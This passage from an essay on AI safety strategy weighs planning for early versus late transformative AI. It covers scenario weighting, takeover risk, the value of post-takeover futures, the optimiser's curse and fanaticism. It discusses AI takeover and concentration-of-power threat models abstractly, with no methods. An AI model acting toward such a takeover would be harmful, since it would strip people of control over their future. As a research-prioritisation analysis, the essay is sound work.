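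The author of the Multiplier post also uses a moderate shift toward early AI, but begins with important decisions instead of the date when AI reaches some level of ability. People will make some of those decisions before AI can do all AI research and others well afterwards. Greenblatt's timelines, which the author broadly accepts, give a 25% chance of fully automated AI research by September 2028. Yet Greenblatt endorsed putting only about 15% of the total importance of decisions before 2029. The post multiplies each period's share by an estimate of leverage and rescales the results:

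| | Before 2029 | 2029–2032 | 2033–2036 | After 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of decision importance | 15% | 25% | 20% | 40% |
| Relative leverage | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1/3 |
| Share after adjusting for leverage | 44% | 24% | 19% | 13% |

The midpoint of the last row falls in 2030, a little after the 20th percentile of decision importance. The author warns that the leverage figures could be badly wrong because they come from a 2024 internal survey that asked a slightly different question.

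The post applies the method to someone considering a master's degree in public policy in 2027 and 2028. The degree would make the person 40% more effective each year until 2036 and make no difference after that, and the person is assumed to have no impact while studying. If all decisions are equally easy to influence, as in the first row, the degree is slightly better: it scores 1.4 × 45 = 63, while starting work immediately scores 15 + 25 + 20 = 60. If work before 2029 has three times the leverage, the degree is much worse, scoring 61 against 87 for starting immediately.

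Even a well-chosen percentile gives only one date, and Delaney accepts that people should in theory weigh their impact across all timelines. He thinks staff at leading AI companies and people in key government roles should focus on very short timelines, and high-school students on longer ones, even if they all agree on the probabilities. He also suggests analysing how much of the field's effort already goes to each timeline, because early AI may deserve more effort than its probability suggests but already be getting it. The Multiplier post's figures give 44% of the weight to the years before 2029, but the post leaves open whether the field's present allocation is far off.

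## What favours planning for later AI?

Most of the arguments for planning for early AI are about how little safety work it will receive. They leave out how good the future would be if that work succeeded, and what people could build with another ten years. Both considerations favour planning for later AI, and for some people they outweigh the advantages of planning for early AI.

### Preventing a takeover and improving what follows

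The note that MacAskill and Taylor wrote for Forethought in January 2026 starts from two quantities. One is the chance of avoiding an AI takeover. The other is the value of the future if humanity avoids one, on a scale where a future after a takeover counts as 0 and the best achievable future counts as 1. Multiplying them gives the expected value of the future, so a piece of work can raise it through either:

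- takeover impact = reduction in takeover risk × value of the future without a takeover
- trajectory impact = improvement in that value × chance of avoiding a takeover

Suppose humanity has a 70% chance of avoiding an AI takeover and the future would then be worth 0.3. A monitoring method that cuts the takeover risk by one percentage point is worth 0.01 × 0.3 = 0.003. A safeguard against coups that raises the value of that future from 0.30 to 0.31 is worth 0.01 × 0.7 = 0.007. The safeguard is useless if AI takes over first, and stopping a takeover achieves little if a dictator then rules for ever.

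People who recommend planning for early AI usually compare only how much they could reduce the risk at each date. MacAskill and Taylor also compared how much the future would be worth.

### AI in 2027, 2035 or 2045

One analysis covers three scenarios, in which companies or governments fully automate AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. In the 2027 scenario, one of today's leading American companies very likely gets there first. Few governments or industries outside software make much use of AI, and no binding international agreement covers it. The takeoff is fast because better software probably drives most of it. A fast takeoff makes it more likely that one company or government gains a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead big enough to dominate everyone else.

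In 2035 the leading AI developer will probably still be American, but it may be a government project or a company that has overtaken today's leaders. China could also be ahead, especially if it can make its own advanced chips. AI at least as capable as today's will have had a decade to spread, which may have improved government decisions but also made propaganda and bioweapons easier to produce.

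By 2045, China and the United States are about equally likely to lead in AI. That date is plausible, as the podcaster Patel (2026) reports in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* that the researcher Ege Erdil's median estimate for full automation is 2040.

MacAskill and Taylor expect takeoff to be slower if it happens later. One reason is that people will probably automate the faster kinds of improvement first, and AI can improve software faster than anyone can build chip factories. Another is that if each improvement in AI is hard to make, AI will arrive later and improve more slowly once it arrives.

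Because of the second reason, the comparison is only a limited guide to deliberate delay. If AI arrives in 2035 because it was hard to build, that is evidence for a slow takeoff. But if a treaty delays until 2035 a system that companies could have built in 2027, people get eight more years to prepare, and the system may still improve just as fast once the treaty ends. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, Ord also worried that computing power could pile up during a moratorium and leave many developers just below the limit, ready to race when the moratorium ends. He also thought a long moratorium might become normal and easier to maintain.

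### What the future is worth at each date

To estimate the value of a future without a takeover, MacAskill and Taylor assumed that nearly all the expected value comes from futures close to the best possible one. They then listed four things that have to go right. Each percentage in the table assumes that humanity has avoided a takeover and all the failures in the rows above.

| | Taylor: 2027 | 2035 | 2045 | MacAskill: 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
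|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extreme concentration of power | 76% | 80% | 75% | 80.1% | 86.5% | 80.1% |
| No other global catastrophe | 97% | 96% | 95% | 98.5% | 97% | 95.5% |
| Enough people in power with good values | 57% | 65% | 55% | 16.0% | 19.5% | 13.7% |
| No failure of reflection or bargaining | 50% | 55% | 40% | 34.5% | 41.6% | 40.1% |
| Product | 0.210 | 0.275 | 0.157 | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.042 |

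A fifth factor, the chance of a near-best future once all this has gone right, could also matter. The authors had no strong view on how it varies with the date, so they set it to 1 throughout. This makes the absolute scores too high but doesn't affect their ratios if the factor is constant across dates.

The future in 2035 is about 1.3 times as valuable as the one in 2027 on Taylor's figures, and almost 1.6 times on MacAskill's. For 2045, the note's printed scores don't match the products of the percentages. It gives Taylor's score as 0.14, but her four percentages multiply to 0.157, so the future in 2035 is 1.75 times as valuable as the one in 2045 in her estimate, rather than 1.93 times. The same correction raises MacAskill's ratio slightly, from 1.58 to 1.62. The earlier example with early, middle and late AI used the printed scores, and Taylor's corrected score raises late AI's share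 of the planning weight there from 5% to 6%.

**Concentration of power.** "Extreme" here means that fewer than 20 people control almost all the world's resources at some point in the next century. Taylor's total risk hardly changes with the date, but its source does. For 2027 she gives the United States an 85% chance of a decisive advantage, with a 22% risk of a coup if it gets one, which contributes 19 percentage points. China has a 10% chance of a decisive advantage and a 50% risk of extreme concentration if it gets one, which adds 5 points. For 2045 the American contribution falls to about 2 points and the Chinese one rises to 25. (These add up to 27%, slightly more than the 25% in her table.)

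**Other catastrophes.** The main dangers are war and engineered pandemics. Later AI gives people more time to prepare defences, but also more years with dangerous tools and no superintelligence to help contain them. This row barely affects the result for either author.

**Good values.** The people in power need to start with values that would become nearly ideal after enough careful thought. MacAskill and Taylor both think this is less likely if only a hundred people share power, which could happen after a very fast takeoff or under Chinese dominance. MacAskill also gives some weight to the idea that people would qualify only if they already sympathise with utilitarianism, the view that we should do whatever produces the most wellbeing overall. This row accounts for most of the gap between his low scores and Taylor's higher ones.

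**Reflection and bargaining.** People could fix their values too early, suppress true ideas or fall for AI-made ideologies. Even those with excellent values could fail to reach agreements with everyone else, for example because others make threats. Taylor thinks manipulation of people's values is a greater danger at later dates. But she sees some advantage in 2027, because a society that had got through a fast takeoff without a coup or a catastrophe would have shown unusual competence.

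MacAskill's figure for this row hardly falls between 2035 and 2045. He thinks a state that controls information might protect people from dangerous ideologies, an argument he got from Taylor. His low score for 2045 comes mostly from the row on values, while hers comes mostly from the row on reflection. Their agreement that 2035 is better is weaker evidence than it looks, because they disagree about why and discussed their reasons with each other.

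### How much can the estimate bear?

The note gives extreme concentration of power as the main reason 2027 does worse than 2035. But without that row, the ratios would still be 1.24 for Taylor and 1.45 for MacAskill. Most of the difference comes from the last two rows, which are the hardest to estimate. A milder concentration of power affects the row on values, so this explanation may still be partly right.

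The assumption about near-best futures matters more. If every future without a takeover is worth at least a tenth as much as a near-best one, the advantage of 2035 over 2027 falls from 31% to 20% on Taylor's figures and from 56% to 16% on MacAskill's. If the minimum is half instead of a tenth, the advantage is 5% for Taylor and 2% for MacAskill. Someone who mainly wants humanity to survive and live reasonably well therefore has little reason to adjust for the value of the future.

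The note's 50% chance of Chinese dominance by 2045 is a guess, though the note gives reasons for it, including China's growing chip industry and its ability to expand industrial production. One reader complained that the note barely explained why the United States should be expected to lose its lead, which is a major premise. If we keep China's chance at 10% in Taylor's first row, her score for 2045 rises to 0.19, still below the 0.21 for 2027. But she also considered Chinese influence when filling in other rows, so dropping the premise entirely could put 2045 ahead.

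MacAskill and Taylor put little weight on their numbers and considered the general method more important than the result. They thought their simplifying assumptions were too strong, and described many of the percentages as "illegible guesses". Before the exercise, they had expected the future to be better if AI came later, because early scenarios seemed so chaotic, but they hadn't fully appreciated how much more influence China might have at later dates.

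### Who should plan for later dates?

According to Forethought, experienced people who can start immediately could reduce risk more in 2027 than in 2035, and this could plausibly outweigh the better future in 2035. For these people to prefer 2045 to 2035, they would need to reduce risk by 1.6 to 1.75 times as much in 2045 as in 2035.

Donors have more reason to plan for AI that arrives around 2035, partly because there would be time to recruit and train people. A slower takeoff could also give donors a long period in which to fund human-level AI researchers that people can still control. Once an AI can do a job, a donor can pay for as many copies as the budget allows, without recruiting each one.

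But the money may not last until then. Part of the safety field's wealth is invested in today's leading AI companies, and MacAskill and Taylor warn that those companies' shares could crash if progress stalls or competitors overtake them. Donors who expect to do the most good around 2035 therefore have a reason to sell some of their AI shares.

The note tentatively recommends planning for dates such as 2045 when working on how to improve the future after a takeover has been avoided. It argues that the chance of avoiding a takeover is higher if AI arrives later, but that it is unclear how a later arrival affects how much anyone can improve the future. Researchers would understand the problems better by then. AI-enabled coups, for example, have received detailed public analysis only in the last few years. But the safety field now has close ties to the leading companies, and would probably have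 less influence over a government project, particularly a Chinese one.

The gain from a higher chance of avoiding a takeover is also limited, because the chance can't go above 100%. Someone who thinks humanity has an 80% chance of avoiding a takeover if AI comes in 2027 can make this work at most 1.25 times as valuable by aiming at a later date, and losing a fifth of their influence would cancel that gain. Someone who puts the chance at 20% could make it up to five times as valuable. The argument for later dates is therefore much stronger for people who expect early AI to end in a takeover.

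### What can people build with more time?

In *Broad Timelines*, an essay for Forethought, Ord argues that people who take later AI seriously should expect the world to have changed by the time it arrives. If transformative AI comes in 2028, the American president, the leading companies and the main technologies will probably be the same as in 2026. By 2035, a financial crash could have removed some of those companies. Export controls could have backfired by pushing China to build a strong chip industry of its own. Unemployment could be above 10%, and voters could be demanding restrictions on AI that seem impossible now.

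This is a reason to avoid plans that depend on the details of today's politics and technology, but it does not make it easier to plan for the details of 2035, which nobody knows. Ord recommends being more open to ideas that wouldn't work in today's world and spending less time following the latest AI news. He also advises against statements that would discredit the field if AI took a long time to arrive.

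Projects that grow over time are useful in many versions of the 2030s. Ord's examples include founding a research field, building a movement, training students and rising through a government department. In 2009 he and MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members promise to donate part of their income. More than 10,000 people have joined, and Ord estimates that this has done thousands of times as much good as his own donations would have done. Ten years ago, he had to ask Allan Dafoe, an early advocate of AI governance, to explain the idea. The field now has hundreds of practitioners.

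These projects succeeded, so a new founder should probably expect less. Growth also takes time. Ord said in his July 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, *Where AGI timelines go wrong*, that dozens of people were working together on these projects five years after he had the idea. That is still a large multiplier, but much smaller than the one the organisation reached after 17 years.

### The book that might come out too late

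Ord hesitated to write *The Precipice*, his book on existential risk, because he thought AI might arrive too soon. The book came out in time, and many people now working on such risks have told him that it inspired them. Later he thought it was too late to write another, but he has since decided that this argument was weaker than it seemed.

He estimates that a book takes about five years to have a real effect, including planning, writing, publication and the year or so in which people read it. He gives transformative AI about a 20% chance of arriving within five years, so the risk of being too late reduces the book's expected value by about 20%. A project that would do ten times as much good as the best short-term alternative would still be much better after that reduction.

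But this calculation leaves out what the short-term alternative would have achieved if AI had arrived early. Suppose short-term work is worth 1 unit if AI takes more than five years, and L units if it comes sooner. A long project is worth M units if AI takes more than five years and nothing otherwise. If q is the chance that AI comes within five years, the long project is better when:

M > 1 + L × q / (1 − q)

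The table shows how large M has to be. Three and nine are the ends of the range calculated earlier for how many times more leverage safety work has if AI comes before 2029 than if it comes around 2036.

| Chance of AI within five years | L = 1 | L = 3 | L = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 | 1.75 | 3.25 |
| 50% | 2 | 4 | 10 |
| 80% | 5 | 13 | 37 |

With Ord's 20%, a project ten times as good as the short-term alternative is clearly better in every column. At 50%, it just breaks even if early work has nine times the leverage, and at 80% it loses unless early work has little or no extra leverage. So the choice between a book and a quicker project can depend almost entirely on someone's timelines, even when everyone agrees how good the book would be.

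Ord's essay allows for early scenarios being more neglected. He guesses that if someone's best option before considering timelines takes five to ten years to pay off, it will still be the best about half the time after considering them.

### The leading reply to Ord

Ryan Greenblatt wrote the most upvoted reply to the essay, according to Wiblin of 80,000 Hours. Greenblatt agreed that timelines should be broad, but thought most people should focus on early AI. He gave a 50% chance of fully automated AI research within five years.

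He also thought early scenarios have more leverage, partly for reasons similar to Delaney's: they are more neglected, more predictable and riskier. He added that people may think more clearly about a concrete situation close to the present than about a distant, abstract one.

He also argued that work for early AI usually remains useful if AI comes late, while work for late AI is less often useful if AI comes early. This is more plausible for methods of supervising or testing models than for influence over today's companies, because Ord expects national or international projects to become more likely over time. Work for early AI also won't produce some of what would be most useful later, such as a senior official who has spent ten years earning colleagues' trust.

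Greenblatt's 50% is for the full automation of AI research. Ord's 20% is for AI that could take over the world and has doubled the pace of scientific progress, which could come some time later. The difference matters for a book because people may still be able to act on what they read between the two events. If automated research quickly left people unable to influence the important decisions, Greenblatt's event would be the better deadline.

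In the interview, Ord agreed with nearly all of Greenblatt's points and said he had perhaps focused too much on the chance of finishing too late. But he didn't think they applied to everyone. He thought someone with a 50% chance of reaching a senior government position on AI by 2035 could reasonably pursue it, and that Greenblatt himself was right to work on the near term.

Another of his examples is a project led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to find a different way of building AI that offers much stronger assurance of alignment. If the project needs eight years, it may be irrelevant to AI that arrives next year. But suppose governments are open to delaying superintelligence in the 2030s. They may agree to a delay much more readily if there is a credible safe alternative to wait for, because they could expect to get the benefits later. Without one, they would have to either accept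 the risk or perhaps give up the benefits for good.

Ord mainly objected to blanket advice that everyone should do only work that produces results within a year, though Wiblin said he hadn't heard anyone give advice that extreme. Ord estimated that about half the plans that would produce results in the 2030s should be replaced by quicker ones. He also thought governments were making a bigger mistake in the opposite direction, by giving too little attention to the chance that AI arrives very soon.

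### Regret is a poor guide

Ord suspects that people avoid long projects partly because they imagine how foolish they would feel if AI arrived first. An author who spent three and a half years on a manuscript would bitterly regret it if transformative AI arrived while the publisher was typesetting the book. Ord accepts this, but says people shouldn't choose a plan based on the fear of feeling like "a chump".

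Minimising the greatest possible regret can lead to the wrong choice. Suppose a long project is worth 3 units if AI comes late and nothing if it comes early, while a short one is worth 1 unit if AI comes late and 3 if it comes early. With a 20% chance of early AI, the long project has an expected value of 2.4 units and the short one 1.4. But someone who chooses the long project could miss out on 3 units, compared with at most 2 for the short one, so this rule favours the short project despite its much lower expected value.

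In 2015 Cotton-Barratt worried about the opposite effect, that people would neglect early AI because preparing for it would probably look silly in hindsight. Which embarrassment people fear may depend on what their colleagues expect. Someone with an unfinished book looks foolish in a group that expects AI next year, but in most government departments it is preparing for AI next year that looks foolish. Neither fear is evidence of how likely early AI is or how much the work would achieve.

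### Problems with no plan for early AI

Ord thinks that people who already work on AI safety are hedging strongly against early AI, and may even be betting on it, though he says it is hard to know everything the field is doing. A reader of his essay disagreed, arguing that the field was doing too little to delay AI and that a lot of research on problems other than alignment relies on an unstated assumption that there will be plenty of time. The reader had seen almost no research reports on how to solve those problems if AI came soon.

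The objection applies to much of the work that MacAskill and Taylor would aim at 2045. For instance, a researcher might spend fifteen years working out how a society should share power with AI systems. If AI research becomes fully automated in 2028, somebody will have to decide this without the researcher's results. The researcher may still be right to plan for 2045 if they could do little by 2028. But the problem also exists in the early scenario, so other people need to have at least a crude answer ready.

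The reader thought the best response to early AI was probably to pause its development. Anyone doing slow research would then rely on other people to gain the time for it, as with Ladish's 30 years.

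## When does betting on an unlikely scenario go wrong?

A researcher who starts a fifteen-year programme and counts on other people to delay AI is making an assumption that may prove false. One such assumption can be reasonable, because an unlikely scenario can still have the largest planning weight. But people can defend almost any plan by describing a scenario in which it would work and then acting as if that scenario were real.

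### Convenient assumptions

Near the end of MIRI's dialogue about the drone company, the investor Amber suggests assuming that everything the security expert Coral has told her about the company's poor chances is false. Amber reasons that she will probably fail anyway if it is true, so any success must come in a world where it is false. She says she makes this kind of assumption whenever winning starts to look unlikely enough. Coral can imagine someone doing this once in a lifetime, for a single unlikely assumption, but calls doing it more than once "sheer madness".

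In 2022 Yudkowsky raised the same objection about people working on AI. He wrote that they rarely stop at one assumption, and that each time they meet another unpleasant fact, they reason that they are doomed if it is true and may as well assume it isn't.

For example, a researcher's plan might depend on AI arriving after 2035, today's leading company still being ahead, its managers adopting the researcher's method, the method working on far more capable systems, and no rival skipping it. Suppose each condition has a 30% chance of being true if the earlier ones are. The last column shows how much more leverage the plan needs to be as good as one that works in every scenario.

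| Assumptions | Chance that all are true | Leverage needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 3.3 times |
| 2 | 9% | 11 times |
| 3 | 2.7% | 37 times |
| 4 | 0.81% | 123 times |
| 5 | 0.24% | 412 times |

Each assumption seems only slightly unlikely when the researcher makes it, but together they describe a world that almost certainly doesn't exist. Coral's limit of one assumption is only a rule of thumb, since a single assumption with a 1% chance of being true is much worse than three with an 80% chance each, which have a 51% chance of all being true. A planner can make as many assumptions as they like if they write them down and multiply the probabilities. Yudkowsky complains that people who reason this way usually don't keep count.

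He also thinks they lose touch with the world as it probably is. If humanity survives, he expects the reason to be that something turned out easier than anyone had predicted, and that people working on the real problem were ready to take advantage of it. Suppose there are ten possible lucky breaks, each with a 2% chance. A team that has bet everything on one of them has an expected benefit of 0.02 breaks. A team that has studied the real problem may be only half as good at exploiting any particular break, but it could use all ten, so its expected benefit is 0.1, five times as much.

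Believing that we are "doomed anyway" can also make harmful plans look harmless. Suppose humanity has a 10% chance of survival, and a bold plan would raise it to 60% if all five assumptions are true but lower it to 9% if they aren't. If the plan has about a 0.24% chance of working, the possible gain adds only 0.12 percentage points to humanity's overall chance of survival, while the likely failure subtracts almost a full point.

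### Playing to your outs

Ladish's *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs* advises people who think AI will probably kill everyone to act like a good player who is losing at the card game Magic: The Gathering. Instead of trying to lose slowly, the player works out which cards could still turn the game around, called "outs", and plays as if one of them will come, even if it probably won't. Ladish doesn't think his strategy differs from Yudkowsky's, but he objects to the phrase "dying with dignity" because it reminds him of a terminally ill patient who has stopped fighting.

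This seems to encourage people to do what Amber does, and Ladish admits the risk. He answers that players have to find a real out before they can play to it. Someone who can't see one should spend their time looking for new alignment strategies, exceptionally talented researchers or policies that would gain time, for example, instead of settling for the nearest thing to an out and trying to make it work.

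Ladish also distinguishes a comfortable assumption from something that has to work if humanity is to avoid extinction. Any successful plan will probably need several things to go right. He thinks it is legitimate to start work on one of them, even if the others will probably not come together in time.

Suppose success requires a reliable test for deception, an agreement between the leading companies, and a government able to enforce it, each with an independent 20% chance. The chance of getting all three is 0.8%. A researcher who raises the chance of a reliable test to 30% raises the chance of success to 1.2%, an increase of half. The proportional increase would be the same however unlikely the other two steps were, because every successful future requires the test. If only a tenth of successful futures depended on the test, the same work would raise the chance of success by a twentieth.

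The distinction is easy to abuse because people tend to think their own speciality is essential. One check is to try to describe a success without it. An interpretability researcher might believe that every good outcome requires reading a model's thoughts, but governments could instead stop companies from building models that nobody can read. If such a success is easy to imagine, that work is useful only in some scenarios and should get ordinary weight in planning.

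A step can also be essential without being worth working on. In the example, the researcher's large improvement to the test adds only 0.4 percentage points, and someone who could do more good elsewhere should work there instead.

### The optimiser's curse

Even a planner who makes no convenient assumptions has to estimate leverage, and will probably choose a scenario because its estimate is high. The estimate can be high because the leverage is high or because the planner overestimated it. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that people who pick the option with the highest estimate should expect it to fall short of that estimate, even if none of the estimates is biased.

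*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) works through a simple example in which three options have the same value. The estimates are right on average, and their errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates is on average 0.85 too high. With ten options, the highest is on average 1.54 too high, because there are more chances for a large overestimate.

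The general proof is short:

1. The highest estimate is at least as high as the estimate for the option that is really best.
2. The estimate for the best option is right on average, so its average equals that option's true value.
3. The chosen option can't be worth more than the best one.
4. So on average, the highest estimate is at least as high as the true value of the option chosen.

The overestimate shrinks as the options' true values move further apart, but more slowly than Smith and Winkler first reported, according to their 2007 correction. If the three true values are one unit apart, the planner picks the best option 73% of the time but still overestimates the value of the chosen option by 0.54 on average, rather than the 0.22 in the original paper. Errors shared across options usually make the problem smaller. For example, if a planner is too optimistic about all AI safety work by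 the same amount, the ranking doesn't change.

The blog post *The optimizer's curse* (2026) points out that someone can overestimate an option and still be right to choose it. If all the estimates are equally noisy, the option with the highest estimate is still the best guess. The ranking becomes unreliable when some estimates are much noisier than others. A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and Wrong-Way Reductions* worried that anyone comparing AI safety research with giving cash to poor people faces this problem.

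In *The best cause will disappoint you*, the blogger titotal simulated a choice between 30 charities whose true effects all came from the same bell curve, with a standard deviation of 100 lives. The errors in the estimates had a standard deviation of 50 lives for half the charities and 200 for the other, more speculative half. A speculative charity had the highest estimate 93% of the time, and it was usually the wrong choice. Funding the non-speculative charity with the highest estimate saved nearly twice as many lives as funding the charity with the highest estimate overall.

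### Correcting an estimate of leverage

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to average each estimate with a prior, meaning what the planner would have guessed before making it:

corrected estimate = α × estimate + (1 − α) × prior

α = 1 / (1 + (spread of errors / spread of true values)²)

When an estimate is noisy, α is small and the prior gets most of the weight.

Leverage varies by multiples, so this is easiest to apply to natural logarithms. Suppose a typical project has 1× leverage and the logarithms of true leverage have a standard deviation of 1, which puts about two thirds of projects within a factor of 2.7 of typical. A planner estimates that a project for a tail scenario has 10× leverage, with a noise of 2 log units, so the estimate could easily be off by a factor of seven. The planner also estimates that a project for a scenario near the median has 3× leverage, with a noise of 0.5 log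 units.

| | Tail project | Near-median project |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated leverage | 10× | 3× |
| Noise in log units | 2 | 0.5 |
| α, the weight on the estimate | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Median leverage after correction | 1.6× | 2.4× |
| Expected leverage after correction | 2.4× | 2.7× |

For the tail project, the logarithm of 10 is 2.30, and multiplying by 0.2 gives 0.46, so the median leverage is e^0.46 = 1.6×. The expected leverage is higher because the true figure could be far above the median but can't go below zero. To account for this, we add half of the remaining variance (1 − α = 0.8) to the exponent and get e^(0.46 + 0.4) = 2.4×.

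The correction turns the tail project's lead of more than three to one in estimated leverage into a small deficit, before the planner accounts for how likely each scenario is. If the tail scenario has a 20% probability and the near-median scenario 50%, the raw estimates favour the tail project by 2.0 to 1.5, but the corrected ones favour the near-median project by 1.33 to 0.47. For the two projects to tie after correction, the planner would need to estimate the tail project's leverage at about 1,800×, and nobody should believe such a high estimate when it is so noisy.

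Reducing the noise in the estimate is more promising. If further study cut the noise from 2 to 0.5 and the estimate stayed at 10×, the tail project's expected leverage would be 7.0×, and the project would come out slightly ahead, 1.39 to 1.33. So a planner drawn to an unlikely scenario should often start by refining the estimate.

A noise of 2 is plausible. The five Oxford researchers who made estimates for Cotton-Barratt in 2015 disagreed by a factor of six about how relevant current work would be and by a factor of more than twenty about how much work later AI would get. If those two disagreements are independent, the researchers' estimates of leverage have a standard deviation of about 1.4 log units. Averaging the five estimates would reduce the noise but wouldn't correct any mistake that all five researchers made.

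The correction also depends on a prior that nobody can check. If the true leverage of tail projects has a spread of 2 log units instead of 1, the 10× project has an expected leverage of 8.6× and beats the near-median one even at a 20% probability. But most of that 8.6× comes from the prior, which gives tail projects an average leverage of 7.4× before anyone estimates their leverage. Titotal warns that such corrections can introduce new errors and count the same doubt twice. For example, the charity evaluator GiveWell already multiplies the measured benefit of deworming children by 0.13 because it depends so heavily on one experiment, and a second discount for the same lucky result would be too much.

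The correction for the optimiser's curse depends on how noisy an estimate is, and unlikely scenarios don't always have the noisiest estimates. AI that arrives soon is usually easier to predict than AI that arrives later. Someone who thinks AI has a 15% chance of arriving by 2028, and is much more likely to arrive in the 2040s, may therefore have a better estimate of their leverage in the 2028 scenario. If so, the optimiser's curse gives them a reason to trust that estimate more than the one for the 2040s.

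### Fanaticism

Another objection is that it is unreasonable to let tiny probabilities of enormous effects decide what to do. Wilkinson's *In defense of fanaticism* (2020) describes a donor choosing where to give $2,000. One charity would be certain to save a person from malaria with the money. The other studies how to run computations on positronium, a form of matter that will be common in the far future. The research almost certainly won't succeed, but if it does, it could allow infinitely many blissful lives. The research's expected value is higher even if its chance of success is 1 in 10^100.

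Fanaticism is the view that however unlikely a gamble like this is to succeed, a big enough finite prize would make it better than a modest benefit one could have for certain. Most people find this absurd. Wilkinson defends it, partly because the alternatives also have strange consequences.

One argument uses a chain of small trades. It seems reasonable to let the chance of winning fall by 1% of its current value if the prize becomes ten times as valuable. Starting from certainty, about 2,300 such trades reduce the chance to one in ten billion. Anyone who refuses the final gamble has to refuse one of the trades and hold that no increase in the prize could make up for that slight drop in the chance.

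Some people avoid fanaticism by putting an upper limit on how much value can count. As the total value approaches the limit, each additional life matters less, so the importance of a future life depends on how many good lives there have already been. A donor might therefore have to find out how happy the ancient Egyptians were before choosing a charity, even though no donation can affect them.

Wilkinson also doubts that our intuitions about small probabilities are reliable. In one experiment, jurors were just as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a false-positive rate of 1 in 100 as on evidence with a rate of 1 in a million.

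Barrett's *In Defence of Moderation* supports the common-sense view. He argues that some arguments for fanaticism only defeat implausible versions of moderation, and that others raise problems fanatics also face. He compares a rule for weighing ordinary risks to classical mechanics, which works for ordinary objects but breaks down at very high speeds. The rule might also break down at a probability of 1 in 10^100.

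Fanatics have problems of their own. In one game, someone tosses a coin until it lands tails, and the prize doubles with every toss. The game's expected value is infinite although every possible prize is finite, so an expected-value maximiser should pay any price to play and will be disappointed by whatever they win. In *Small Probabilities and High Stakes*, Tarsney (2026) takes a position in between: reasonable people can differ, within limits, about how much weight to give unlikely outcomes.

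Someone deciding whether to prepare for a scenario with a 10% or 20% probability doesn't need to settle this dispute. People who would ignore a chance of 1 in 10^100 still take a 10% chance of rain seriously. The value of the far future also cancels out when the stakes are about the same in both scenarios, so the choice between preparing for early AI and preparing for late AI doesn't depend on an astronomical number. Stacked assumptions and noisy estimates are a problem at any probability. Stacked assumptions can also make a bet much less likely to succeed. If a bet on a 20% scenario relies on two further assumptions that are each 20% likely, the probability that all three hold is 0.8%.

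The objection does matter to someone who defends a plan with a one-in-a-trillion chance of success by pointing to how many people might live in the future. It may also matter to a small donor choosing between AI safety and malaria nets, because a donor's chance of preventing a catastrophe can be tiny even if the catastrophe is likely.

The chance is less extreme for a full-time researcher. In the small example near the beginning, a year of work had about a 1-in-12,500 chance of preventing a disaster if aimed at the 80% scenario, and 1 in 5,000 if aimed at the 20% one. Most people wouldn't ignore a 1-in-5,000 risk of dying in an operation. Someone who dislikes long shots should prefer to work on the unlikely scenario here, because that work is more likely to prevent a disaster.

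### Wanting to make the difference oneself

Few researchers will see it that way, because they want their own work to have mattered, and work on an unlikely scenario will probably look wasted in hindsight.

*On the desire to make a difference* (Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues, 2022) argues that wanting to make a difference oneself can lead to different choices than wanting the world to be better. In its example, Evie believes that giving $1,000 to reduce the risk of human extinction has the highest expected value. She also knows that it will almost certainly achieve next to nothing, so she is tempted to give to a health charity that will probably do a modest amount of good. She might call this risk aversion, but the risk she is avoiding is that her own money will have no effect. Someone averse to risk in how the world turns out might well give more to prevent catastrophes, though the paper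 says this aversion could also lead them to give less.

The same aversion can reverse the choice between a likely and an unlikely scenario. Suppose a researcher's contribution is 1 if they worked on the 80% scenario and it happens, 10 if they worked on the 20% scenario and it happens, and 0 if they prepared for the wrong one. The expected contribution is 0.8 for the likely scenario and 2 for the unlikely one. But if the researcher's satisfaction grows with the square root of the contribution, a contribution ten times as large is only 3.2 times as satisfying. Expected satisfaction is then 0.8 for the likely scenario and 0.63 for the unlikely one, so the researcher feels safer choosing the likely scenario even though its expected benefit to the world is less than half as large.

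To show that such preferences aren't purely benevolent, Greaves and colleagues use a coin toss. If nobody acts, the world will be worth 10 after heads and 0 after tails. Option A adds 10 in either case, making the world worth 20 or 10. Option B adds nothing after heads and slightly more than 20 after tails, making the world worth 10 or slightly more than 20. Both options give a half chance of 10, and B's other outcome is slightly better than A's, so anyone who cares only about the world should choose B. But someone who wants to be sure of contributing will choose A. With square-root satisfaction, they will do so unless B adds more than 40 after tails. (The paper mentions a limit of 22.5, but the two options don't balance until 40.)

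The problem gets worse when several people think this way. In another example, Rio and Renzo can each choose a safe project that saves two lives but does a little harm, or a risky one that saves either four lives or none. The risky projects are linked so that if both are chosen, exactly one will succeed. If Rio and Renzo both dislike the risk of achieving nothing, they will choose the safe projects and save four lives with some harm. If they had both taken the risk, they would certainly have saved four lives with no harm.

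Two researchers, one specialising in AI that arrives early and the other in AI that arrives late, are in much the same position as the risky pair. One of them will have prepared for the wrong date, but together they cover both. If each insists on a project that is sure to be of some use, the world may be less well prepared. This loss doesn't arise if a general project does as much good in expectation as a specialised one, as the monitoring method did compared with the security measure.

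Greaves and colleagues suspect that people often want their own lives to be meaningful. They don't claim that this is immoral, but they think it is odd to look for meaning in helping others and then choose the option that helps less. A research manager may still have to allow for this desire for meaning, since someone convinced that their work is pointless may do it badly or quit, which lowers the project's leverage.

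The wish to matter can also affect what people hope for. Greaves and colleagues describe Jon, who can join the rescue after a landslide. In a severe landslide he would save six people and fourteen would die, and in a mild one he would save two and one would die. Jon hopes for the severe landslide because he would save more lives. His hope does no damage, because he can't affect the landslide. A researcher who has staked a career on early AI may be tempted to hope for it in the same way, but this hope could do damage because such researchers often publish forecasts that other people use to plan.

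## How much of a research result would have come anyway?

Jon can take credit for the six people he would save in the landslide only if no other rescuer would have reached them. The same is true of research, where replaceability is the extent to which others would have produced the same result anyway, perhaps later. Several groups often work on similar problems with similar tools, so a team that succeeds has usually brought a result forward by some months or years. Most of the value of the team's work then depends on whether anyone needs the result during that time.

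### Bringing a result forward

Suppose a research programme delivers a result at time A, and others would have delivered it at time B. The deadline is the last date on which the result can affect the outcome.

- If the deadline comes before A, the result is too late and the programme changes nothing.
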